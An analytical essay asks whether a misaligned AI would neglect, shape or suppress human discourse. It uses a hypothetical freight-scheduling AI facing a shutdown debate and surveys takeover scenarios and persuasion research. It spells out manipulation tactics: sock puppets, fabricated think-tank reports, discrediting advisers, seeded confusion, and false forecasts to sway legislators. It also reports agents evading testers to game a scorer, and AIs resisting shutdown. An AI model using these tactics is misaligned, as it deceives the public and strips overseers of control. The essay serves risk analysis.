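# Would a misaligned AI ignore, shape or suppress human discourse?

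## What the question means

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most writing on such systems is about whether one could take control of the world and whether people would survive that. A narrower question is what it would do about human discourse, meaning what people say to one another in public and in private, and the channels that carry it. Some writers expect a powerful misaligned system to leave discourse alone, since it could achieve its goals without anyone's consent. Others expect it to steer what people believe, or to watch and silence them. Another view is that people could lose control of public debate without any system aiming for that.

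Suppose a company has put one powerful AI system in charge of scheduling freight, electricity and hospital supplies across several countries. Two engineers publish logs showing that the system diverts computing capacity to a purpose nobody gave it. Within days, newspaper columnists, a transport union and a few dozen legislators are arguing that the company should switch off the system, which can read both the logs and the arguments.

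A misaligned AI might neglect human discourse, meaning that it does nothing about the public debate over it. Columnists write and unions vote as they would about any other machine. Neglect describes only how the AI treats discourse, so an AI that copies itself into foreign data centres while people talk, or even prepares to kill them, still counts as neglecting what they say.

Shaping means changing what people believe, want, notice or expect of each other. The system could post under thousands of false names (sock puppets) to make shutdown look like a fringe cause. It could leak a scandal about the engineers on the morning of the parliamentary hearing. It could also send each undecided legislator an accurate estimate of how many patients would go without medicine in the first week after a shutdown. Sending the estimate counts as shaping even though it deceives nobody, because a system could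 win the debate by choosing which true things to tell people.

Suppression means stopping people from communicating, whether by removing or obstructing what they say, intimidating them, or cutting the channel they use. For example, the system might delete the engineers' post, lock union organisers out of their accounts, threaten to release a columnist's private messages, or take down the mobile network the night before the vote. The line between shaping and suppression is blurry. Moving the engineers' post from first place to fifth in a news feed is shaping, but ranking it so low that it reaches no one counts as suppression because it obstructs the post.

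Surveillance, the collection of information on what people say and do, can serve either shaping or suppression. Reading the organisers' messages reveals which legislators are wavering, which helps with shaping, and who is arranging the march, which helps with suppression. The reading does not by itself change the debate. But if the system lets people know that it is reading, some of them will stop talking, and the surveillance has then become intimidation.

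### Misalignment, takeover and decisive advantage

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects several definitions of misalignment. Some locate it in a system's goals, others in behaviour that results from faulty objectives. On any of these definitions, a system can be misaligned and harmless, such as one that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The freight system has to be much more misaligned than that. Either it gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing control of their affairs, or it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Thorstad calls the first catastrophic underweighting and the second rapid swamping.

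Takeover here means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that people cannot reverse. Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses the word as shorthand for total human disempowerment. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, describes much the same outcome, in which AI systems rather than humans determine what happens. He adds that this could involve killing people or merely "containing" them so that they cannot interfere. If people are contained, the question still applies after a takeover, because they go on talking and a system in control can ignore, shape or suppress what they say. If everyone is killed, it applies only to the time before their deaths.

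A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no opponent or coalition could stop its holder. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the size of the lead required depends on circumstances, because a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. For that reason, Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) proposes a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A system could pass that threshold long before it became unstoppable, and until then, what people tell each other and agree to do can still decide the outcome.

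### Why very different goals favour the same means

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His later short version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. The machine has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire resources, because they help it play better, and to resist being given another goal, because it would then play less. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds money to the list, for chess books and tutors. In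 *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the pattern into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. It says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent system to value what people value.

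The argument applies even to goals that look modest. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count, and it would keep checking as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued more. There are exceptions, the clearest being Omohundro's example of a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will seek power. He argues that the second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all of them to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The argument for catastrophe requires the still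 stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Karnofsky thinks disaster is likely by default, but he concedes that the step from unintended aims to control of the world is less convincing than the rest of his case. Thorstad's objection also applies to discourse. The freight system might refrain from silencing the engineers, even if doing so would be useful, if it valued honesty or open debate enough.

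There is now some evidence for the weaker claim that AI agents pursue such means at all. In July 2026, weeks after Thorstad's paper, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another that their testers had not allowed. About 700 of them attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, mostly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reported that the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. That looks much like the resource acquisition Omohundro described. It is not evidence that the agents sought lasting control over people, since they were trying to get a passing score.

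Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most careful answer to how much convergence predicts. Tarsney models an agent as choosing a path through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. The agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and it picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and allowing any assignment of values. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if an agent drawn this way is more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this test under several definitions. But no definition that meets the test can rank every pair of options by power, and where two options are unranked, we can't predict which the agent will choose without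 knowing its goals. Convergence predicts best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

In the shutdown case, we can easily see that staying on usually leaves the system with more power than going off. Without knowing its goals and situation, we would find it much harder to tell whether it gains more by flooding the debate with false names, cutting the phone lines or keeping quiet. According to Bostrom, we can likewise predict that the agent will pursue the convergent means, but "not the specific actions that the agent would take". So instrumental convergence gives a misaligned system a reason to care whether people switch it off, but it doesn't determine whether the system would ignore, shape or suppress human discourse.

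### Indifference as a motive and as conduct

People who say that a misaligned AI "would not care about us" may mean that people do not figure in its goals (indifference as a motive) or that it would not interfere with what people say (indifference as conduct, or neglect). It is easy to infer the second from the first, but the inference is invalid.

One of Bostrom's examples shows why. He describes a system whose only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible. That goal doesn't refer to people, and the system neither likes nor dislikes them. If it replaced the freight system, it would compute fewer digits for every hour it was switched off. The company would switch it off if enough legislators demanded it, and the legislators are listening to the columnists and the union. A radio interview with one of the engineers would therefore affect how many digits the system computes,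 so the system would have a reason to change what the engineer says or who hears it. If the off switch stopped working, that reason would disappear, although the goal would be the same. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, and he notes that human beings might be among them.

Karnofsky gives the example of an AI assistant that can use a web browser and has instructions to buy a great television at a great price. Sending a seller a deceptive email could be part of a good plan for doing this, much as sacrificing a piece can be part of a good plan for checkmate. "Malice and other human-like emotions aren't needed", Karnofsky writes. He does not claim that a shopping assistant is likely to behave this way, and he expects companies to notice and correct the crude cases. The example shows only that an AI can manipulate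 people in pursuit of a goal that isn't about people.

One cannot infer a system's motive from its conduct. A system might delete frightening news because it greatly values people's peace of mind. Another might leave every newspaper alone because nothing printed there could affect it.

### Three phases

The answer also depends on which of three phases the system is in. In the first, it has not shown its aims, and people think it is doing the job they gave it. In the second, an open contest, enough people know otherwise and can still do something about it. In the third, people can no longer undo the system's control. The freight system moves from the first phase to the second because of the engineers' logs.

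The phases are defined by what people know and what they can still reverse, not by the system's abilities. A system might already hold a decisive strategic advantage while everyone trusts it, and the contest could then be very short or never take place. The contest could also start early. Sotala points out that a system may turn on its creators without trying to take over the world, for instance to act more autonomously or to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AI systems. How early it does so depends on its goals and assets and on those of its rivals. After an early break, there could be a long period in which neither side has won and both have reason to care what the public thinks.

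A system's behaviour in the first phase is poor evidence of how it will behave in the others. Karnofsky compares the problem to detecting a coup, where the plotters behave well until they have a real chance of success. If developers penalise the deception they catch, they may train a system never to deceive when someone might notice, which would look the same as honesty until the checks failed.

A misaligned AI's treatment of human discourse can change from one phase of a takeover to the next, even if its goal stays the same. Bostrom allows that an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi might for a time do best by cooperating with people, but he argues that its behaviour would change at once if it expected more digits from destroying humanity. Before anyone suspects the AI, a deleted post might give it away, so it has reason to leave the debate alone or to limit itself to influence that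 passes for ordinary helpfulness. During the contest for control, it has less of a secret to protect and the public can still shut it down, so blunt measures such as cutting the phone network become more attractive. Once its control is secure, no vote or march can reduce the number of digits it can compute, and it might ignore protests far louder than the ones it had worked to prevent. It would have reason to go on listening if it still needed human labour, or if people who were free to talk could build a rival.

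## The case for neglect: a system that can bypass people need not manage what they say

The freight system has a reason to follow the newspapers because legislators read them and can have it switched off. People who expect neglect think a sufficiently advanced system would run its own power stations, factories and robots, so nothing people said to one another could help or hinder it.

The argument starts with a system whose goals do not mention people and which gains technology that lets it act without them. Human opinion then cannot affect whether the system succeeds, so effort spent on managing opinion would be wasted, and the system would put that effort into something else.

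### From indifference to neglect

The premises come mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about whether humanity would survive a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every capacity. Its claims about goals and technology also apply to public debate, though that is not its subject.

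The best-known statement about goals comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The sentence goes on to say that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. Yudkowsky later made the same point to the economist Bryan Caplan in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Caplan (2016), though a sceptic, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

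Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to leave people out because developers can train its behaviour but can't choose the goals that result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their comparison with human evolution. Early humans who liked sweet food got more energy and survived more often, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. A system trained to please its users might likewise end up with a goal far removed from human welfare.

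*The Problem*, a 2025 MIRI essay, asks the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, as a minimum estimate of a superintelligence's technological ability. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can test, build and copy themselves quickly. The result would be what Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing if every human died of a plague. People disagree about how soon that could happen.

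An economist might object that even a self-sufficient system would keep trading with people, because Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. A system that traded with people would have some interest in what they thought. MIRI replies that people did not keep "trading" with horses after the car arrived, but turned the surplus horses into glue. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade and assumes that both parties continue to exist. It does not guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and energy needed to keep that party alive. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, claims more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

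If all this is right, a shutdown order or a strike would not threaten a system that generates its own electricity, does its own repairs and can stop anyone who approaches. If the system could also prevent people from building a competitor, their opinions could no longer affect it.

We can write the last step as a comparison of costs. Let V be the value the system places on reaching its goal, p its chance of success if it leaves human discourse alone, q its chance if it interferes, and c the cost of interfering. Interference pays only if

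(q − p) × V > c.

If nothing people say can change the outcome, q equals p, the left side is zero, and any cost at all is too much.

People would not survive this kind of neglect. According to MIRI, machinery that copies itself exponentially could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the system no longer saw people as a threat. MIRI compares people to crabgrass at a construction site. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with orangutans, whose forests people clear because they want the land, although most people wish orangutans well. The columnists in the freight example might write accurately about the rising temperature, and the unions might march against it, until the harvest failed, and the system would have no need to censor them.

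MIRI gives another reason to expect extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with neglect. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, so a system with an easy way to eliminate potential rivals would probably use it. A system that killed people for this reason would have to think their plans could still affect it, so it would have reason to listen to them while they were alive.

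### What Sable does with people

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about how an AI takeover might go. A company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, and on Sable's first night runs it on 200,000 AI chips to work on a set of mathematical problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the book came out. Sable could prove it but decides not to, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants" (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Withholding the proof is a small act of shaping human discourse, since it keeps Sable out of the news.

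Sable soon needs much more from people. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. When Galvanic releases a smaller version to the public, Sable can build a profile of every person on Earth and work out how to manipulate each one.

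Over the next two months the copies befriend isolated people, run social media personas through human proxies, and swindle vulnerable people. Some earn money as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video for job interviews. Sable influences lobbyists and manipulates the algorithms that rank social media posts. It also tries to get into biology laboratories, partly by bribing researchers. Three months later it focuses mainly on competing AI projects. It corrupts their training runs, creates scandals at the companies and turns researchers against their employers.

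Sable does not kill everyone at this point because, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it could not survive without people to maintain the data centres. Instead it designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes about a dozen kinds of cancer a month later. Governments devote every available chip to running the small version of Sable, because it can design a cure for each patient. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the gaps in the workforce have ended all resistance to automation, so Sable doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept it.

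Sable starts to ignore people only in the last chapter, after the friendships, bribes and lobbying of the earlier ones. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week it is building factories the size of molecules. Alexander writes that it "no longer needs humans and has no reason to hide". It may kill the survivors deliberately, or they may die because it has boiled the oceans to cool its reactors.

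So the scenario does not support pure neglect. Sable manages people for about three years because it needs their labour, money, computing power and trust, and it ignores them only after that, for whatever time they have left. The book's general argument follows the same order. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs might at first get people to act for them by persuading them, paying them, or blackmailing them with stolen secrets. Their real example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that an AI can raise money by asking in public, which is easier than raising it for a purpose it must keep secret.

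Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of the story as illustrations and predict only that humanity loses. They are therefore not committed to the view that an AI would spend three years manipulating people. A system that got molecular factories in its first month could skip most of the manipulation.

Alexander objects to the plot because Sable becomes dangerous overnight through a fictional technique that lets it think better the more chips it uses at once, and he doubts that anything like it exists. He prefers the scenario in *AI 2027*, which he worked on, where companies gradually hand a misaligned AI control of the economy because doing so makes economic sense. People would have to keep agreeing to the next step for years, so their opinion of the system would matter throughout, and a more gradual transition would delay the point at which the AI could ignore what they say.

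### The argument from avoidance

A milder version of the case does not depend on human extinction. Its defenders draw on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to subjugate or eradicate them.

The biological part of the argument is that creatures with conflicting aims usually settle into some stable arrangement. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could try to exterminate bees but depend on them for pollination. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, and swimmers who see jellyfish generally go elsewhere, while most people never think about plankton.

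The game-theoretic argument is that destroying an opponent tends to get harder and riskier the further it goes, because the survivors adapt, hide and retaliate. Criminal gangs often divide up territory for this reason instead of fighting until only one is left. Defenders of the argument add that greater intelligence would make elimination easier, but it would also make avoidance and cooperation easier, so the usual pattern should hold.

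Even if this is right about survival, only the relationship with plankton is a model for an AI that ignores what people say. An AI that cooperated with people because it wanted their labour would care whether they trusted it and whether they were planning to strike. The defenders accept that such cooperation might look like domestication, and farmers manage their animals closely. An AI that only wanted to avoid conflict would still need to know what people intended, as a diver looks out for jellyfish.

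The argument about survival also has problems. Most of the species that people leave alone have never been in the way, and many live where people never go. Their survival is weak evidence of how we would be treated by a system that wants the same land, minerals and electricity as we do. A better comparison is the plants and animals of a cleared rainforest, which the argument's defenders mention as an exception.

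The claim about intelligence is weaker than it looks, because greater intelligence may not make avoiding an opponent and eliminating one easier by the same amount. Avoidance takes effort every year, while elimination has to be done only once. A large enough advantage also prevents retaliation, which was what made fighting so damaging. For centuries people could do little about smallpox except try to keep away from it, but they eradicated it once they had a good vaccine and could organise a worldwide campaign.

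In one variant of the argument, an AI would go elsewhere. An article in Live Science suggests that AI would prefer space, since it does best in a cold vacuum, and that it has no reason to compete with people for a wet planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by imagining a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reaches the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in two billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but a stranger who asks will probably not get the money, because Arnault's willingness to give has little to do with the size of his fortune. Similarly, whether an AI would want to spare people depends on its goals regarding them.

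Yudkowsky's second reply concerns the companies that build these systems. If an AI from OpenAI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems. His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the software the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start the software, and made the software output the answer.

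The example shows persistence at a set task, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight in the solar system. Yudkowsky's point about the companies is stronger, because it doesn't require every AI to be ambitious. Even if most misaligned systems left without causing trouble, their makers would keep building new ones until one stayed. A system that had left would then have to worry about its successors, and so about whether people were planning to build them.

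### What people do about insects' signals

People who expect neglect often say that a superintelligence would treat us the way we treat ants. We build roads over their nests without wondering what the ants are telling one another.

One answer is that people ignore ants partly because they can't talk to them. A colony could perhaps clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, less than a human cleaner charges for an hour, if anyone could explain the job to it and agree on a price. AI systems can already talk to people and so could hire them. But if a machine could do the same job for less, the system would use the machine, and the comparison with horses would apply again.

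People interfere with insects' communication when it harms their interests, and this is a more useful comparison for discourse. The female codling moth, whose larvae tunnel into apples, attracts males with a pheromone, a chemical signal that they detect. Many fruit growers hang hundreds of dispensers per hectare that release a synthetic copy of this scent. The males follow false trails or stop responding to the scent, so fewer females mate and fewer apples have larvae in them. Growers also bait traps with the scent to count the moths and decide when to spray. The dispensers are comparable to obstructing human discourse, and the traps to surveilling it.

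Beekeepers do something similar when they blow smoke into a hive before opening it. Among other effects, the smoke masks the alarm scent that bees use to summon one another to sting. People put out sweetened poison for ants, which carry it back to the nest and share it as food.

None of these people needs to hate insects, and the beekeeper may be fond of bees. The main objection to the case for neglect is that indifferent agents interfere when they benefit from it. To predict whether people will jam an insect's signals, we need to know how much the signals harm them and how much effort jamming would take.

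If anything, the insect comparison understates the problem. Unlike moths, people can discuss what threatens them and act together against it, for example by cutting off an AI system's electricity or funding a rival system. Their communication could therefore harm the system far more than moths' signals could harm a grower. While the system is still vulnerable to people's decisions, the comparison suggests that it would interfere with what they say.

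Those who expect neglect can reply that an AI with a large enough advantage would not need to manage what people say. A grower who moved all the trees into a sealed greenhouse could take down the dispensers, because the moths outside could go on signalling without affecting the apples. Sable is in this position in the last chapter of its story, when people can no longer do anything that matters to it.

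This is a good reply, but it requires the system to have a more complete advantage over people than it first appears to. A more powerful system gains less by interfering, since people are less able to hurt it, but interfering also takes a smaller share of its resources. Reading every public post on Earth might take a negligible share of a superintelligence's computing capacity. In the formula above, q − p and c both shrink as the system grows stronger, and neglect follows only if q − p shrinks faster.

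Yudkowsky's arithmetic about sunlight shows how small the risk from people would have to be before a superintelligence neglected them. If it would not give up one part in two billion of its sunlight for something it didn't value, then by the same reasoning it should not accept a one in two billion chance of losing everything if it could remove that chance with a smaller share. A human government would ignore a risk that small, but a system of the kind Yudkowsky describes would do so only if monitoring what people say took more resources than removing the risk was worth. A system content with a good enough chance of success could neglect people at a much higher level of risk, but Yudkowsky doubts that training will produce many such systems.

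The case for neglect is strongest if the system controls what people can do, because it then has less reason to control what they say. Building a rival superintelligence takes advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and years of work. A system that controlled every chip factory and power station could let people call for a rival freely, because they could not build one.

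## The case for shaping: influence over people as a route to power

An AI that does not yet control chip factories and power stations depends on the people who do. It needs computing power, money, permission to act and, if it has no robots, people to do physical work. People who expect shaping argue that the easiest way to get these things is to influence whoever can supply them, because people are open to influence and influence looks like ordinary politics.

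Suppose the freight system is trying to get a second data centre. Seizing one would take weapons or robots that it doesn't have, and a failed attempt would probably end in its shutdown. It could instead send the company's directors a forecast showing that a second data centre would cut hospital shortages by a third. Directors read memos like this every week, and if they turn the proposal down, the system has lost nothing and can try again next quarter. While people control the supplies, influencing them greatly improves the system's chance of success, and the risk is small because nobody would punish it for sending a memo.

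The forecast might even be true. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. Binder compares the persuader to a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy or sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. Buyers and sellers also gain, because neither has to wait for the other. An AI could likewise search for actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. Binder treats this honest method as a lower bound on AI influence, and expects even that bound to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system. But a deal that benefits both parties can still harm everyone else. The directors would get fewer shortages and the system would get its data centre, while the public would have to live with a more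 powerful misaligned AI.

### From a "superpower" to ordinary lobbying

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Manipulation would be most useful during what Bostrom calls covert preparation, when the AI has a long-term plan and pretends to be nice. After that it acts openly, and it may begin by killing people to remove opposition.

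The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person compares to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared to a mouse, which has a far smaller brain but is not under the elephant's control.

A few years later, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considered what much weaker persuasion could do in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it. His examples included software that tests which messages work on whom, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that study a target's conversations and tell a human user what to say next. He argued that small improvements would still matter. For example, a 10% rise in the rate at which an idea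 spreads would give it about eleven times the audience after 25 rounds of retelling. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would use such tools on themselves and each other, which would make ideologies harder to leave and society worse at noticing problems, including dangerous AI. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) left open whether persuasion was a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or just one factor in how the world might change.

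Linch (2026) goes further in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in December. Linch argues that an AI would rely heavily on superhuman manipulation in many of the takeovers that are most likely and could come soonest, and thinks many people in AI safety are wrong to treat persuasion as just one of many things to track.

Linch sets a much lower bar for "superhuman" than Bostrom did. An AI qualifies if it is meaningfully better than the best human persuaders in several important respects, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch thinks current systems are within the human range but could well exceed it soon. Linch also defines "persuasion" broadly, to include lies, true but selective facts, and changes to what people want or pay attention to. The definition excludes only crude threats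 and crude bribes.

This definition is so broad that almost any takeover that relies on human cooperation will involve persuasion. However, some of the best-known scenarios don't require the persuasion to be superhuman.

Linch wrote most of the essay before the evaluator METR reported in November on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Linch now considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards pausing AI as the greater priority. The order affects whom a misaligned system would need to persuade. If persuasion comes first, the system might spend years trying to influence officials, investors and the public while human engineers still do the research. If automated research comes first, the system would need the trust of only the few people who supervise it until it became superintelligent, which could happen inside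 one company.

### How influence could turn into control

A misaligned AI may need to influence very few people. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. The committee does so out of fear of China, but an AI able to sway two of the ten members could decide a similar vote, whatever the public thought. The head of an AI company would be even more useful to persuade, because the company's models write other firms' software and talk to a large part of the population.

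If a decision-maker's adviser distrusts the system, the system has a reason to discredit the adviser. A post from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI assistant tries to do this over a month. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report, fabricated by the AI, purports to show that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions were consistently wrong. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the worst counterarguments available. The politician has also learned to listen to the AI, after dismissing its warning about an infrastructure bill and then having to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

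The post's main point is that an AI would influence people by earning their trust, not by giving a sales pitch. If it is nearly always right, people have good reason to trust it, and officials who check everything it tells them will fall behind those who don't. A lie would then look just like the many useful truths it has told them. The post claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, like dropping a loyal adviser, and says it probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

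It also answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly, to which it replies that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests, but an AI that knows a politician well can present most requests as good for re-election. The third is that the truth will come out, but tobacco executives claimed for a long time that smoking was safe, despite others' attempts to correct them. An AI that selects what a politician reads could also leave the correction out.

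Human experts already mislead politicians, often by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived it. But a human adviser usually reaches only a few officials, who hear from other people and do most of their own thinking. If one AI wrote the briefings for a whole cabinet and summarised the replies, both protections would be weaker. The danger would then come more from how much officials deferred to the AI than from how persuasively it wrote. The post therefore recommends preventing copies of an AI used across government from sharing a large memory, and placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies.

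Paul Christiano discussed a more public kind of influence in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, held in Toronto on 9–11 November. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are personal judgements, and his account of how an AI might resist control doesn't depend on them.

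Christiano said that an AI operating against a company or a government could recruit human allies (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). These allies would not have to know its goals. The freight system could find them among patients whose medicine now arrives on time, shippers whose profits depend on its schedules, and engineers who have grown fond of it. It might only introduce these people to one another. Half a dozen capable people who all trust the same go-between can achieve a lot, and many human leaders owe their position more to bringing such people together than to any brilliant plan. A system with too few real allies can invent them, as a Claude agent did in a case that Field (2026) describes in *‘Sock puppets’*.

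Christiano added that an AI could play people with conflicting goals off against each other. The coalition against the freight system includes a transport union whose members have competing interests. Road hauliers and rail workers would each lose out if the other group got priority after a shutdown. The system could send each group accurate figures on what the other stood to gain. The two groups, which both initially wanted the shutdown, might then spend the month before the vote arguing about its terms.

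An AI could also make it hard to tell who was responsible for events. In Christiano's example, a government takes dramatic action to shut down AI or reassert control, and a person on the street might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, from a government abusing AI, or from technology companies abusing it. Suppose officials cut the power to the freight system's data centres and the phone network fails within the hour. Some people blame the system, some blame the officials, and others suspect the company of staging the whole thing. Causing this confusion is easier than convincing people of a particular story, and the system doesn't need to convince them, since people who disagree about whom to stop are unlikely to stop anyone. Their suspicions would also be reasonable, because governments and companies really do misuse technology.

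Some influence changes only what people expect of each other, not their opinion of the AI. Linch gives the example of a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup. If every general believes this, each has a reason to go along, and the belief becomes true.

The same thing can happen in a parliament. Say that twelve undecided legislators all privately favour switching off the freight system, but each will vote for it only if at least five of the others do, because being in a small losing minority would hurt them at the next election. Either all twelve vote for the shutdown or none do, and both outcomes are stable because no legislator would want to switch alone. The system then circulates a forecast that only three of them will support the shutdown. The legislators believe it and all vote against, so support is even lower than forecast, although none of them has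 changed their mind about whether a shutdown would be a good idea.

Finally, a system could reassure the public that its developers had solved the alignment problem. An AI that gains political power early still can't run a power grid or a mine without people. If people believed that AI was safe, they would have good reason to let it manage the building of robots, which would end its dependence on human workers. Observers would struggle to detect this, because a world where developers really had solved alignment would look much the same until the last step. In both cases, people would trust AI, build robots and hand over more and more work.

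### The influence campaign in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI uses most of these methods. Its dates are early even by its authors' median estimates, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. By September 2027 in the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, grow in influence and avoid shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

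The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Public opinion turns sharply against the company, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In response, the government joins the committee, which votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

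Agent-5 begins with office politics. With access to the company's emails and chat logs, it can tell which evidence would make the committee stop the project and which would make it trust Agent-5 more. It makes sure the first kind never appears and the second appears quickly and looks impressive. China, three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning.

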